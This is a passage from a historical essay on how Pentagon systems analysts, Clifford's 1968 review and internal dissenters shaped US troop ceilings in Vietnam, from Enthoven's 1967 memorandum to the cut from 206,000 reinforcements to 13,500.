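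The staff's second objection was that the office had compared enemy attacks, which were single fights, with whole allied operations. An operation could involve several battalions for weeks, and it counted as one operation "with contact" even if it included a dozen fights. The staff said the office should have compared fights the enemy started with fights the allies started. They were right, and the 39 percent figure for battalion days, a finer measure of effort than the number of operations, suggests that a fairer comparison would have narrowed the gap.

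The analysts answered that the Army's definition suited a war like Korea. In Vietnam the enemy needed only to lose men slowly enough to outlast the Americans, so control of casualties was what mattered. The analysts had the stronger argument on this point, because an enemy who could keep a presence and avoid battle could defeat a strategy of attrition without ever dominating anything. The Army could fairly have added that an enemy who avoids battle by staying in the jungle leaves the villages to the other side, and that the Saigon government was supposed to take advantage of this.

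The office also printed replies other than the Army's. A June 1967 article recommending small long-range patrols over large sweeps drew two rebuttals in the following months, and articles on air and artillery strikes drew others. In a November 1968 survey, 52 of 55 recipients called the publication useful. One headquarters said the publication met no essential need there but asked to keep receiving seven copies.

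### Enthoven's race

Victor Heyman of the office's Southeast Asia staff had the first full draft of its case ready on 28 April. The draft began by pointing out that the request lacked analysis. Enthoven, the Pentagon's chief analyst, thought it missed the larger issue and rewrote it. In the finished memorandum of 1 May, he told McNamara that he was "far less concerned" by the lack of analysis than by the strategy that such a troop increase implied.

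Enthoven attributed the enemy's strength to nationalism, which he called "the strongest political current in the world today". The North Vietnamese had watched the Japanese and the French come and go, and he argued that bombing could not hurt them badly enough to make them give up hope of winning all of South Vietnam. They were counting on American opinion to end the war, and Enthoven thought they could be right. He saw the war as a race to build a South Vietnamese nation that could stand by itself before American support gradually ran out.

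Enthoven argued that more troops would speed the loss of American public support for the war. He thought the public minded casualties and the diversion of money from programmes at home, but perhaps most of all the escalation itself, which had gone on without a break since 1961 and which reinforcements would prolong. He suspected that Hanoi would keep its losses low enough to bear but high enough to tempt the Americans into sending more men, until the voters rejected the war.

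Enthoven also argued that more American troops would slow South Vietnam's own development. In the northern provinces, the Marines could keep the Viet Cong from controlling an area, but fewer people there lived in "secured" places at the end of 1966 than at the beginning. In Operation Fairfax, on the edge of Saigon, three American battalions had joined three South Vietnamese ones for what was supposed to be a short stay. Two and a half months after their planned departure, the Americans were still there and were killing less than one Viet Cong a day per American battalion. Villagers liked the Americans but would not commit themselves until they knew the Viet Cong had gone for good. The South Vietnamese soldiers looked worse than before by comparison, partly because they lacked supplies such as barbed wire. Enthoven remarked that sending more American troops would certainly bring more barbed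 wire, but that this was "the hard way" to get it.

He also argued that reinforcements would raise prices and so hurt the officials and soldiers on whom Saigon depended. Prices had already risen 20 percent in the first three months of the year, or 7 percent excluding rice. The argument had helped to hold down Program 4, but it did not last through the spring. A Pentagon paper later that month said that the economy could probably absorb the cost, and the Pentagon Papers historians later suspected that limits on local spending had mostly been a sophisticated way to justify limits on troops.

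The 28 April draft set out the recommendations in full:

- Approve no additional forces and hold firmly to the Program 4 ceiling.
- Tell MACV to submit a plan by 1 August to make South Vietnam's forces more effective.
- Tell MACV to submit another for the American forces, with more long-range patrols, fewer battalions guarding fixed positions and better use of helicopters.
- Look for ways to make a long war cheaper.

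Enthoven added that the government should explain to the voters that any further escalation would go into building a nation the Americans could leave.

The analysts went further in an appendix, arguing that Westmoreland needed 28 fewer battalions than Program 4 provided. At the end of 1966 there were 98 American and other foreign infantry-type battalions in the country. They counted 34 patrolling around bases, 46 on operations that followed good intelligence, and 18 whose operations were "predictably unproductive". The analysts reasoned that since the enemy had 151 battalions and had not won a battle, 46 were enough to handle 151, or about one for every three. At that ratio, the 18 unproductive battalions and 10 more on their way could handle another 84 enemy battalions, for a total of 235, but the enemy had never had more than 155.

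In July 1965 the Joint Staff's planners had wanted four allied battalions for each enemy battalion. Two years later Enthoven's office accepted one American battalion for every three enemy battalions. The two calculations are not strictly comparable, because the earlier one included South Vietnamese troops, but they show how much the estimate of troops needed depended on the ratio the planner started with. The analysts' ratio left out the South Vietnamese battalions that were also holding the enemy back. The analysts also took the absence of enemy victories as proof that the force was large enough, although the enemy might have been waiting. They did say that only events in the field could confirm their ratio.

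### McNaughton's draft and the Chiefs' answer

When Enthoven took the memorandum to McNamara's office on 1 May, he found that McNamara was thinking along the same lines and had already asked McNaughton to draft a presidential memorandum. The Pentagon Papers describe Enthoven's figures as "the kind of back-up McNamara understood and appreciated", and say that they supported beliefs he already held. There is no record that Enthoven left the signed paper behind. The source for the meeting is Philip Odeen, who worked for Enthoven and would have had more reason to exaggerate the effect of Enthoven's memorandum than to play it down.

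McNaughton thought an early draft too timid. It would have given Westmoreland 80,000 men, which put off calling up the reserves but settled nothing. On 6 May he warned McNamara that they were falling into "the trap that has ensnared us for the past three years". He predicted that new messages would arrive in six months with the requirement still at 201,000 or more. He wanted to argue out the "philosophy" of the war first, and then have Johnson give Westmoreland a number and tell him "that will be all, and we mean it".

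The draft of 19 May began by stating that there appeared to be no attractive course of action. Osnos, an editor of McNamara's memoir, calls it McNamara's first written break with Johnson. The draft compared two courses. Course A would meet Westmoreland's full request, adding 200,000 men in two batches and intensifying military action, especially against the North. Course B would add no more than 30,000 men and concentrate the bombing on the southern part of North Vietnam.

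McNaughton used Westmoreland's own claims to argue against the request. He asked why, if the enemy had passed the crossover point, the Americans could not finish the job with the troops they had, and how more troops would help if the enemy could fight "from the bushes". He reminded Johnson that McNamara had predicted in December 1965 that there would be a standoff at a higher level, and had reported in October 1966 that it had more or less arrived. McNaughton also briefly included Enthoven's finding that the enemy could adjust his actions to his supplies and manpower, and make government difficult in much of the country, almost regardless of how many Americans were there.

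The question McNaughton called the toughest was what calling up the reserves would lead to. Sending 200,000 men meant calling up about as many reservists and enlarging the armed forces by 500,000. He expected this to cause a bitter debate in Congress, which would create irresistible pressure to mine North Vietnam's harbours and send troops into Laos, Cambodia and perhaps the North itself, with the risk of war with China or the Soviet Union. The draft rejects Course A mainly for that reason, and would have done so even if all of Enthoven's numbers had been wrong.

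The Chiefs answered on 31 May that McNamara should not send the paper to the president. They saw an "alarming pattern" in it, a retreat from the national objective that Johnson had approved in March 1964. Under the draft, the United States would commit only to letting the South Vietnamese decide their own future, and only for as long as they helped themselves. The Chiefs called Course B "making do". They complained that McNaughton had assembled Course A from proposals they had made separately, and had added ground operations that they had said only might become necessary. McNaughton's staff agreed that the Chiefs had never recommended the package, but still thought it fair to reject Course A because it could lead to those operations.

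The Chiefs argued that the enemy had always kept pace because the Americans had built up slowly enough to let him, and that a fast, large increase would open a gap he could not close. They estimated that Course A would provide 484 additional battalion-months of fighting power by mid-1969, and Course B 183. But battalion-months measure the force the Americans committed, and if the enemy started most of the fights, he could avoid the additional battalions. The Chiefs also believed that the public would willingly accept a reserve call-up, though they admitted that this judgement was as uncertain as McNaughton's.

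Other officials took positions closer to McNaughton's. William Bundy asked whether the Americans had passed "another kind of 'cross-over point'", beyond which each addition to their own effort made the South Vietnamese do less. Katzenbach recommended 30,000 men, spread over eighteen months so that Hanoi would not conclude that the build-up had ended. Rostow was less persuaded. According to a note in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1964-1968, Volume V*, he told Johnson that the draft was a reaction against the Chiefs that went "a bit too far", and that he thought Westmoreland would need more men.

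### The compromise at 525,000

The argument then turned to how many troops the services could supply without calling up the reserves. The Chiefs put the figure at about 70,000 by mid-1968. The services could meet the whole minimum request by March 1968 if Johnson called up reservists, but otherwise not until September 1969.

The analysts helped by looking for men already in Vietnam who could be spared. Heyman visited the 1st Logistical Command, the Army's main supply organization there, where the commanding general remarked that he had "just about the right number of men". Heyman asked the personnel section how many that was and learned that it was 58,000, although Program 4 had approved 70,000. Other analysts calculated that hiring Vietnamese civilians for support jobs could free 20,000 to 25,000 American soldiers. McNamara took up the idea enthusiastically. He had heard that MACV insisted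 that Americans make up at least half the workers at each major port, and he wanted to know why it was 50 percent "and not 40% or 60%".

In July McNamara went to Saigon to settle the figure with Westmoreland, and Johnson approved a ceiling of 525,000 troops, known as Program 5. The Pentagon Papers describe the outcome under the heading "Slightly More of the Same". The new ceiling was 42,000 to 55,000 above Program 4, depending on which Program 4 total is used. Enthoven had recommended no increase and McNaughton at most 30,000. Westmoreland got between half and two-thirds of his minimum request and about a quarter of his optimum request.

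No calculation in the spring's papers produces 525,000. The number was probably what the services could send without the reserve call-up that Johnson had refused since July 1965. Enthoven's memoranda did not create that limit, and McNamara did not need them to change his mind. But they gave opponents of the request a reason to think that refusing it would do little harm, which mattered because Westmoreland and all the Chiefs were saying otherwise. With the 56 fights and the loss table, McNamara could say that the extra men would probably not have won the war. Otherwise he would have had only a political argument, and would have had to tell Johnson that refusing the request meant denying the generals the means to win.

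The analysts had less success in changing how the troops already there were used. Westmoreland accepted a new ceiling but kept his strategy, and nobody had settled the philosophy of the war. The messages McNaughton had predicted arrived nine months later, with a request for 206,000 more troops.

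## The request for 206,000 more troops in 1968

On 26 January 1968 Westmoreland sent Washington his assessment of the past year, writing that the enemy had lost control of large sectors of the population and was resorting to "desperation tactics", and that he was optimistic about 1968. The Tet offensive began four days later, during the lunar new year holiday, when thousands of South Vietnamese soldiers were on leave. At least 84,000 North Vietnamese and Viet Cong troops attacked five of South Vietnam's six autonomous cities, 36 provincial capitals and 64 district towns. They fought in the streets of Saigon and held most of Hue for nearly a month.

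Hanoi had hoped that people in the cities would rise up and the Saigon government would collapse, but neither happened. MACV estimated that nearly 50,000 of the enemy died in the first month, along with more than 2,100 American and 4,000 South Vietnamese soldiers. The attackers lost the battle, but Americans who had heard that the enemy was running out of men now doubted the reports of progress.

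### The warnings before Tet

Clifford, who replaced McNamara in early 1968, said in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Interview with Clark M. Clifford* (1981) that he knew of nobody who had foreseen such a debacle. But some analysts had come close. According to Cosmas, intelligence officers at MACV and the CIA's Saigon station forecast in October and November 1967 that the enemy would attack across the country early in 1968, including in the cities. Senior officials doubted it because they thought the enemy was too weak to hold the cities and too well informed to try. They were right that the enemy was too weak, but they did not consider that Hanoi might misjudge its own strength.

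By late December Westmoreland expected the enemy to make a "maximum effort", but he thought the main danger was in the far north, around the Marine base at Khe Sanh, and that the attack would come before or after the Tet holiday. He still let a subordinate move troops back from the Cambodian border, so 27 American battalions were near Saigon when the enemy attacked.

The measures of progress covered enemy dead, enemy strength and the population in secure hamlets. None showed how many men the enemy could assemble for a few days of fighting in cities, where they had rarely fought. The body count could even make preparations for the city attacks look like American progress. In the autumn of 1967 the enemy lost thousands of men in border battles fought partly to draw attention away from the cities, and American officials took those battles for failed enemy attempts at attrition.

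A month after the attacks, Enthoven's analysts wrote that the Americans had become "mesmerized by statistics of known doubtful validity" and had trusted only those that showed progress. They also thought that officials had relied too much on captured documents and had judged the enemy's intentions instead of his capabilities. Cosmas's account suggests nearly the opposite, that officials had documents describing the plan but dismissed them because they thought it was beyond the enemy's capabilities.

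### Wheeler's visit to Saigon

At first Westmoreland did not ask for large reinforcements. He thought the offensive had failed, and he knew that Johnson wanted to stay within the ceiling of 525,000, which the services had not yet filled. General Wheeler pressed him, cabling on 7 February, "if you need more troops, ask for them." Westmoreland's replies were so vague that Rusk joked about "a poor colonel doing the drafting". On 12 February Westmoreland wrote that he needed troops "desperately". Johnson sent about 10,500 at once but put off deciding whether to call up the reserves.

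Wheeler was also worried about the strategic reserve, the forces the United States kept at home for emergencies elsewhere. It had shrunk from nine Army divisions and three Marine divisions in June 1965 to fewer than five Army divisions and little more than one Marine division by early 1968. In January 1968, North Korea had seized an American intelligence ship, the *Pueblo*. The Joint Chiefs recommended sending Westmoreland no reinforcements unless Johnson called up reservists to replace them. The Pentagon Papers describe this as perhaps the first time in the war that the Chiefs had opposed a field commander's request for troops.

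Wheeler flew to Saigon on 23 February. In three days he and Westmoreland put together a request for 206,756 men above the ceiling, which would have brought the total to 731,756. The men were to arrive in three groups, by 1 May, 1 September and the end of December.

Wheeler and Westmoreland later called the request a contingency plan, and Wheeler said that only the first group was a firm request. Cosmas largely accepts this. In his account, they meant to send the later groups only if the military situation worsened or if Johnson allowed ground operations outside South Vietnam. Otherwise those troops would stay at home and rebuild the reserve. One of Westmoreland's senior staff officers reported Wheeler's view that "the President must act or we are all in trouble".

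In his report to Johnson on 27 February, Wheeler justified the whole number by the danger in Vietnam and described the first attacks as "a very near thing". He did not mention rebuilding the reserve or placing conditions on sending the later groups. On 2 March Westmoreland listed uses in Vietnam for all the troops, including clearing the northern provinces and creating a mobile force of two divisions. Wheeler probably cared most about the reserve and Westmoreland about the war, and one large request served both purposes. But Johnson's advisers could judge the number only as what the war required, because Wheeler had presented it that way.

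### Clifford's questions

On 28 February Johnson asked Clifford to lead a review of the request and report by 4 March. Wheeler and Westmoreland expected Clifford to be more willing to escalate than McNamara. At the first meeting Clifford said the real question was whether the United States should continue on its present course, not whether to send 200,000 more men. He also asked whether that course could succeed even with many more troops than that.

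In an interview for the Boston broadcaster WGBH, Clifford recalled asking the military how long the war would take, how many more troops it would need, and whether 206,000 would be enough. Each time, he said, "They didn't know." The only plan was to wear down the North Vietnamese until they had had enough, and nobody could show that this point was near. Clifford said he had turned against the war before he submitted his report.

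He was speaking years later, but the papers from the review contain no such estimates either. The Joint Staff compared five options, from no new troops to 196,000, and wrote that the largest would allow "early and sustained operations" and faster progress, but gave no dates or final total. They also appear to have assumed that the enemy would send no more units, although the CIA told Clifford that Hanoi could probably send enough within ten months to offset any of the increases. On 4 March Clifford's group told Johnson that the force needed to destroy the enemy or drive him out "cannot even be estimated". They saw no reason to believe that 200,000 more men, or two or three times that number, could do it.

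### What the analysts calculated

Leslie Gelb of International Security Affairs led the officials who drafted the group's paper. They asked Enthoven's office for supporting studies, and Enthoven sat on the board that reviewed the drafts.

The analysts first checked whether the services could supply the troops. They found that if Johnson called up the reserves, the services could deliver the ground battalions faster than Westmoreland had asked, although some helicopter units would not be ready until 1971. They then compared five force levels.

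| Change in US troops | Ground combat battalions | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 fewer | 103 | $23 billion |
| None | 112 | $25 billion |
| 50,000 more | 118 | $28 billion |
| 100,000 more | 124 | $30 billion |
| 200,000 more | 133 | $35 billion |

The largest increase would have added 37 percent to the troops and 40 percent to the cost, but only 19 percent to the battalions that did most of the ground fighting. Gelb's drafters noted that Hanoi had kept about one battalion in the field for every 1.5 American ones. At that ratio it could match 21 more American battalions with 14 of its own, and it had 45 to 70 in reserve.

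The drafters also estimated what attrition could achieve. Each American battalion had been killing 70 to 100 of the enemy a month. Even if the number of battalions doubled, they estimated, the enemy would lose at most about 20,000 men a month. Infiltration from the North could supply 13,000 to 16,000, and the Viet Cong could recruit the rest. Westmoreland's request would not have come close to doubling the number of battalions. At the same rates, 133 battalions would have killed 9,300 to 13,300 a month, and infiltration alone could have replaced nearly all of them.

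This calculation leaves out prisoners, defectors and men disabled by wounds, and the omission favours the drafters' conclusion. Adding MACV's allowance of 35 wounded for every 100 bodies raises the top figure to about 18,000. Hanoi would then have needed 2,000 to 5,000 southern recruits a month, about what American estimates for 1967 already assumed. The enemy could therefore still replace its losses, as Enthoven had told McNamara in his 1967 loss projections.

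The analysts also re-examined the Hamlet Evaluation System's gains for 1967. They found that 60 percent of the increase in the secure population came from officials adding hamlets to the count, deleting others from it, and revising population estimates. These changes explained half the increase from January to June and all of it from June to December. Counting only people whose hamlets had changed grade, the analysts found that the secure population had fallen by 10,100 in the second half of the year.

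The analysts made some doubtful claims of their own. They wrote that the offensive appeared to have killed the pacification programme "once and for all", but within weeks pacification teams were returning to villages that Viet Cong units had left to attack the cities. To show that the war was a stalemate, the analysts listed 200,000 enemy killed in three years, although in January their own study of captured documents had put the number for 1965 to 1967 at 127,400.

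Gelb's first draft proposed that American troops protect the populated areas near the coast instead of pursuing the enemy. Wheeler objected that this would bring more fighting into the cities and kill more civilians. He also corrected the drafters' complaint that MACV had not clearly said how it would use the extra men. MACV had sent a detailed list on 27 February, but it apparently never reached the civilians. The Pentagon Papers note that the drafters listed no disadvantages of their own strategy.

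The final memorandum was a compromise. Clifford recommended sending about 22,000 men, calling up 262,000 reservists, and deciding on the rest of the request after further study. The memorandum contains little evidence that he had already turned against the war. The next day Rusk suggested limiting the bombing to the southern part of North Vietnam, and Clifford objected that Hanoi should have to give something in return.

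### From 206,000 to 13,500

The figures below do not include the troops Johnson had sent in February.

| Date in 1968 | Reinforcement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | 206,756 | Wheeler's request |
| 4 March | 22,000 | Clifford's recommendation, with the rest deferred |
| 13 March | 30,000 | Approved by Johnson |
| 16 March | 43,500 | Planned, with support for the February units |
| 22 March | 13,500 | Support for the February units only |

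Wheeler warned Westmoreland on 5 March that he was unlikely to get more than the 22,000. Five days later the *New York Times* reported the request for 206,000 and the argument over it, and the report caused an uproar in Congress. On 12 March Senator Eugene McCarthy, running against the war, nearly beat Johnson in the New Hampshire primary. The next day a Gallup poll found that 69 percent of Americans favoured a phased withdrawal once the South Vietnamese could take over the fighting.

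The London gold market suspended trading in the same week. Speculators doubted that the United States could maintain the dollar's value in gold while running large deficits, and Congress had not passed the tax increase Johnson wanted. The analysts estimated that Westmoreland's request would have added $10 billion a year to the cost of the war.

These events help explain why Johnson cut the reinforcement from 43,500 to 13,500, but they came too late to explain why he set aside most of the 206,000. Politics had also influenced that earlier decision. Support for the war had been falling since February, and Johnson had resisted calling up the reserves since 1965. During the review, Phil Goulding, the Pentagon's head of public affairs, ranked the options by how the public would react and put sending more troops with no other change in policy last.

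The military case for reinforcement had also weakened. By 24 March, when Wheeler met Westmoreland in the Philippines, the enemy had not launched a second wave of attacks and the South Vietnamese army was in good condition. Westmoreland agreed that he could manage with the 13,500 troops, a number Johnson and his advisers had chosen on 22 March. *Foreign Relations, 1964-1968, Volume VI, Vietnam, January-August 1968* lists the Treasury secretary but no military officer among the guests at a three-hour White House lunch that day.

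On 25 and 26 March Johnson consulted a group of former officials and retired generals known as the Wise Men. Dean Acheson, Truman's former secretary of state, told him that most of them thought the United States could not achieve its aims in the time it had left and should begin to disengage. Most had supported the war, and their change of mind affected Johnson. But he had already cut the reinforcement and was planning to announce a limit on the bombing, so Cosmas doubts that their advice was decisive.

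On 31 March Johnson told the country that he was stopping the bombing of most of North Vietnam, sending the 13,500 men and not running for re-election. According to the LBJ Library (2025), officials later revealed that the bombing had stopped north of the 20th parallel, and they soon moved that line south to the 19th. The new troop ceiling was 549,500. On 3 April Hanoi agreed to make contact.

### How much the analysis mattered

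Johnson later attributed the smaller reinforcement to the better military situation, the budget and opposition at home. According to the Pentagon Papers, he changed policy because his civilian advisers, above all Clifford, had concluded that the troops would not make victory more likely, and because he wanted to reunite the country. Clifford gave similar reasons in an interview published by UMass Boston. He thought Johnson had little basis for siding with the generals once his top advisers had changed their minds, but that Johnson's sensitivity to public feeling may have mattered more. The calculations therefore probably influenced Johnson mainly through Clifford.

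McNamara had received much the same calculations in 1967, and the result was a compromise at 525,000 troops. Westmoreland had then forecast two more years of war with the full reinforcement, while the analysts had forecast ten, and officials could choose between them. In 1968 Clifford asked the military directly for its forecast and the assumptions behind it, and nobody would give him one. He was Johnson's friend and had supported the war, so Johnson could not easily dismiss his doubts as McNamara's old objections. Tet had also discredited the earlier forecasts, and nobody can say whether Clifford's questions would have had the same effect without it.

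Clifford gave a different reason in public for limiting the American effort. Time reported that in his first speech as secretary he said the "increased effectiveness" of South Vietnam's government and forces would allow the United States to level off its effort and later reduce it. The CIA had told him on 1 March that the South Vietnamese army was far more likely to weaken than to recover.

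## How dissent was handled

Clifford had opposed escalation before 1968. In late July 1965, while still a private adviser, he spent hours trying to talk Johnson and McNamara out of sending ground troops. Once Johnson sent them, Clifford supported the war. *A Retrospective Preface Thirty-five Years Later*, by Thomas Hughes, who headed the State Department's intelligence bureau from 1963 to 1969, names more than a dozen officials and senators who argued against escalation in private and defended it, or kept quiet, in public. Hughes points out that many of them confided only in the president, so they had little idea how many others agreed.

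### The complaint about the 1963 statistics

In February 1963 the intelligence agencies drafted an estimate that found "very great weaknesses" on the South Vietnamese side. CIA Director John McCone sent it back and told the drafters to interview officials with experience in the country, mostly from the military and the CIA's operations branch. The version they published in April said that "Communist progress has been blunted". Within weeks Buddhist protests threw the government of President Ngo Dinh Diem into crisis. A gloomier estimate that summer copied long passages from reports by the State Department's intelligence bureau.

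In the autumn the bureau used the military's own figures to challenge its reporting. Roger Hilsman, the assistant secretary for the Far East, suspected that officers in Saigon were reporting progress that did not exist. At his request, the bureau's South Vietnam analyst, Louis Sarris, compared the figures from before and after July 1963. Viet Cong attacks had risen, while Viet Cong casualties, weapons losses and defections had fallen. Hughes sent the paper to Rusk on 22 October. Its abstract, which the State Department's *205. Editorial Note* reproduces, called the statistics "neither thoroughly trustworthy nor entirely satisfactory". Sarris nevertheless thought they showed that Saigon's military position might have slipped back six months to a year.

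The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent McNamara a long complaint listing subjects on which they considered themselves expert and civilian analysts inexperienced. McNamara forwarded it to Rusk with a note saying that if Rusk would say that the State Department did not issue military appraisals without consulting the Pentagon, "the matter will die." Sarris took this as a threat to go to President Kennedy. Hughes recalls that McNamara and the Chiefs recommended reprimanding the bureau's staff, if not firing them.

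McNamara's note concerned who had the right to assess the war and did not address whether Sarris was right. Hughes told Rusk that he had not taken the job to be told what to report, then sent him a rebuttal by Sarris, which conceded that military assessments were basically the Defense Department's responsibility. Rusk gave McNamara the assurance he wanted.

The military's own figures soon supported Sarris. According to *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 1*, MACV's report on 1963 reached Washington by February 1964 and showed downward trends in almost every area. Johnson had apparently read Sarris's paper in December, a few weeks after he became president, and he mentioned it in his memoirs.

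John Prados, writing for the National Security Archive, concludes that Rusk's promise had no effect, because Rusk never enforced it and nobody complained about the bureau's later reports. Hughes says that his staff did consult the Pentagon from then on. Sarris recalled that his office was busy with political reporting long afterwards, so it gave the military less to complain about. The lack of further complaints could therefore mean that the first one had worked.

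### FitzGerald and Humphrey lose their access

Desmond FitzGerald, who ran the CIA's operations in the Far East in the early 1960s, briefed McNamara every week. According to the best-known account, in the journalist David Halberstam's *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), FitzGerald told McNamara that most of his statistics were meaningless, and McNamara never asked him back.

Other journalists also told the story. In Time's *Pentagon Papers*, published before Halberstam's book, McNamara asks why FitzGerald doubts the data, FitzGerald answers, "It's just a feeling," and McNamara later orders his staff never to let him in again. In the magazine profile *McNamara: The Light That Failed*, FitzGerald asks to make a personal comment and says that "facts and figures are useful, but you can't judge a war by them." Time gave no date or source, and the versions disagree about how the conversation began,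 so the exact words are doubtful. If the story is broadly true, McNamara lost a briefer with long experience in Asia because FitzGerald could not express that experience as a number. McNamara could have asked what he had seen or heard that gave him the feeling.

Vice President Hubert Humphrey lost his access in February 1965. He had criticized the proposed bombing at a National Security Council meeting before Rusk suggested that Hughes brief him on the latest intelligence. Humphrey and Hughes spent an afternoon and evening in Georgia going through the estimates. Humphrey decided this was his last chance to prevent the escalation and asked Hughes, who had once worked for him in the Senate, to help draft a memorandum to Johnson.

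Humphrey's memorandum of 17 February dealt with politics, the subject on which he thought Johnson would trust him most. He argued that Americans would not support a long war they did not understand. The public had turned against the Korean War by 1952, even though the United States was fighting under the United Nations against an open invasion. In Vietnam the government had neither advantage. Humphrey expected opposition to come from Johnson's own side, including liberals, unions and churches. But Johnson had just won a landslide, so Humphrey told him that 1965 was "the year of minimum political risk" for cutting his losses.

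According to Hughes, Johnson was furious and shut Humphrey out of Vietnam policy for the rest of the year. Norman Sherman, Humphrey's press secretary, writes in Washingtonian's *Lyndon Johnson and Vietnam* (2014) that a vice president has a legal right to attend the National Security Council, so Johnson moved discussion of Vietnam to meetings that Humphrey could not attend. Sherman attributes the exclusion to Humphrey's remarks at the council rather than the memorandum. Lawrence, in *The Prisoner of Events in Vietnam*, finds no definitive evidence that Johnson read the memorandum, although Johnson's aide Bill Moyers said he had delivered it.

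Humphrey recovered some of his standing by visiting Vietnam for Johnson and defending the policy in public. He did not break with it until September 1968, when he was the Democratic candidate for president. When he phoned Johnson to say that he would call for an end to the bombing of the North, Johnson replied, "I take it you are not asking for my advice."

Johnson also distanced himself from an adviser who wanted more force. Ford writes in *Revisiting Vietnam* that McCone lost his close relations with the president because he called for heavier bombing in April 1965. McCone resigned later that month.

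### George Ball's memoranda

Ball, the under secretary of state, opposed the war for almost two years while keeping his access to Johnson. On 5 October 1964 he sent Rusk, McNamara and McGeorge Bundy a long memorandum. According to the State Department's *370. Editorial Note*, the memorandum set out four options: continuing as before, taking over the war, bombing the North and working for a political settlement. Ball argued against bombing, citing a government group's conclusion the previous winter that it would probably fail.

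Ball's memorandum shocked McNamara. Ford quotes the historian Stanley Karnow, who wrote that Ball's opinions disturbed McNamara less than his rashness in putting them on paper, where someone might leak them. In his memoir, *In Retrospect* (1995), McNamara admitted that he had discussed the memorandum only with Rusk and McGeorge Bundy, and said they should have taken it to Johnson at once and sent it to specialists across the government for evaluation. Officials did not formally discuss it until 7 November, when it became one of the papers before William Bundy's working group, whose final options all involved attacking the North.

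Ball put his case to Johnson in a memorandum on 1 July 1965, which ADST, an archive of diplomats' oral histories, identifies as "A Compromise Solution for South Vietnam". He told Johnson that nobody could promise him victory, however many troops he sent. He warned that heavy American casualties would start a "well-nigh irreversible process", because the government could not then stop short of its goals without humiliation. Ball thought humiliation was more likely than achieving those goals, even after "terrible costs". Johnson heard him out on 21 July and announced the build-up a week later.

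Ball was useful to the officials he disagreed with. Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, sent Johnson a memorandum on Vietnam on 17 February 1965. Bundy (1965), in *146. Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*, told Johnson that he had asked Ball to answer it and that a telephone call to Stevenson was not urgent.

Ball's own position also weakened over time. In *Interview II* (Ball 1971), he said that his successive memoranda to Johnson, which ran to the middle of 1966, were a "falling back" from his more categorical starting position.

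### The CIA paper in the sealed envelope

Most official analysis in these years dealt with how to win. Few officials asked what would happen if the United States lost, although fear of losing was the main reason for fighting. In June 1964 the CIA's Board of National Estimates questioned the domino theory, the belief that the loss of South Vietnam would bring down the rest of Southeast Asia. The board thought only Cambodia was likely to fall quickly. Ford complains that McNamara quotes the board selectively in his memoir, so that the board seems to have confirmed the theory.

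The CIA returned to the question in 1967. On 12 September Helms sent Johnson "Implications of an Unfavorable Outcome in Vietnam", a 33-page paper that drew on the views of more than thirty CIA officers. According to Lawrence's *The Consequences of Defeat in Vietnam* (2011), the paper anticipated long negotiations in which the United States would make concessions, rather than a sudden collapse. The Communists would then take power, perhaps within a year of the end of the fighting.

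The CIA paper "Implications of an Unfavorable Outcome in Vietnam" assessed the likely damage region by region. Laos and Cambodia would probably become Communist. Malaya, Burma, the Philippines and Indonesia would probably not, if Washington gave them fresh assurances. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would stay on the American side, and most European allies would understand that Vietnam had never mattered to the United States as much as Europe did. The paper suggested that the worst harm might be "self-inflicted", through bitter division at home. It concluded that the risks of failure were "probably more limited and controllable than most previous argument has indicated".

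Helms was nervous about sending this paper. He told Johnson that it was not an argument for ending the war and that "we are not defeatist out here". He delivered it in a sealed envelope and promised that no other official would see it. McNamara, who was then looking for a way out of the war, did not read it until he was writing his memoir in the 1990s. Johnson left no record of what he thought of it. In the same week, the CIA compromised in a document that many more people would read, when its representatives in Saigon agreed to leave the militia out of the count of enemy forces.

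The paper's forecast was largely right, since the Americans negotiated an agreement in 1973 and Saigon fell two years later. Its argument was less dangerous than Helms's precautions suggest. Hughes points out that the agencies published an official estimate with a similar conclusion in 1968 and circulated it normally, though by then Johnson had already decided to limit the war. In September 1967 the paper could have supported McNamara's case, because it addressed the objection he found hardest to answer, that a compromise would wreck American credibility everywhere.

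### McNamara's memorandum and departure

McNamara based his public confidence on statistics. In May 1962 he told Sheehan, "Every quantitative measure we have shows we're winning this war." In private he was often less sure. On 27 January 1965 he and McGeorge Bundy warned Johnson that the current policy could lead only to "disastrous defeat". They offered him a choice between using more force and negotiating, and both men leaned towards force, so McNamara's early doubts helped to enlarge the war.

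By late 1965 McNamara was pressing for a halt to the bombing, and in December he told Johnson that no military effort could guarantee victory. He was also talking to Senator Robert Kennedy, the late president's brother and Johnson's main rival in the party. After Kennedy made a public statement about Vietnam in February 1966, McNamara told the press that they had spoken only briefly about it. According to *McNamara in Crisis, 1966–1968*, they had spoken at least five times in the days before the statement. Johnson distrusted Kennedy, so these conversations could make McNamara's doubts look like disloyalty.

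In August 1966 McNamara received a CIA study he had requested, "The Vietnamese Communists' Will to Persist", which concluded that Hanoi could sustain a long and growing war despite the bombing. On 14 October, after a trip to Vietnam, he wrote to Johnson that in the contest for the population the Americans were "no better, and if anything worse off". Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, flew home with him. In his memoir *Secrets* (2002), Ellsberg recalled that McNamara insisted on the plane that things had got worse, then told reporters after landing that he had seen great progress in every part of the effort. Ellsberg had become a fierce opponent of the war by the time he wrote this, but the October memorandum confirms that McNamara was privately pessimistic that week.

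McNamara gave Johnson his clearest dissent on 1 November 1967. He recommended stopping the bombing of the North, holding American troops at the level already approved and handing more of the fighting to the South Vietnamese. He wrote in a covering letter that these were his personal views and that he had not shown them to Rusk, Rostow or Wheeler.

Johnson never replied to McNamara. He had the proposals passed, without McNamara's name on them, to Clifford and several other trusted advisers, who advised against stopping the bombing. On 18 December Johnson wrote a note for his files saying he disagreed mainly because he thought Hanoi and the American public would take a halt as a sign of weakening will.

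In late November Johnson surprised most people by announcing that McNamara would become president of the World Bank. Ford calls this the "coup de grâce". McNamara had told Johnson that spring that the bank job interested him, so the move was partly his own wish. He wrote in his memoir that he did not know whether he had quit or been fired. He stayed at the Pentagon until the end of February 1968 and did not criticize the war when he left. He first wrote publicly in 1995 that he and his colleagues had been "wrong, terribly wrong".

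McNamara's memoir is unreliable on how early he understood this. Ford shows that he left out or misdescribed several warnings the intelligence agencies gave him in 1964. His memoranda of 1966 and 1967 are better evidence because he wrote them before he knew how the war would end.

### Dissent with and without figures

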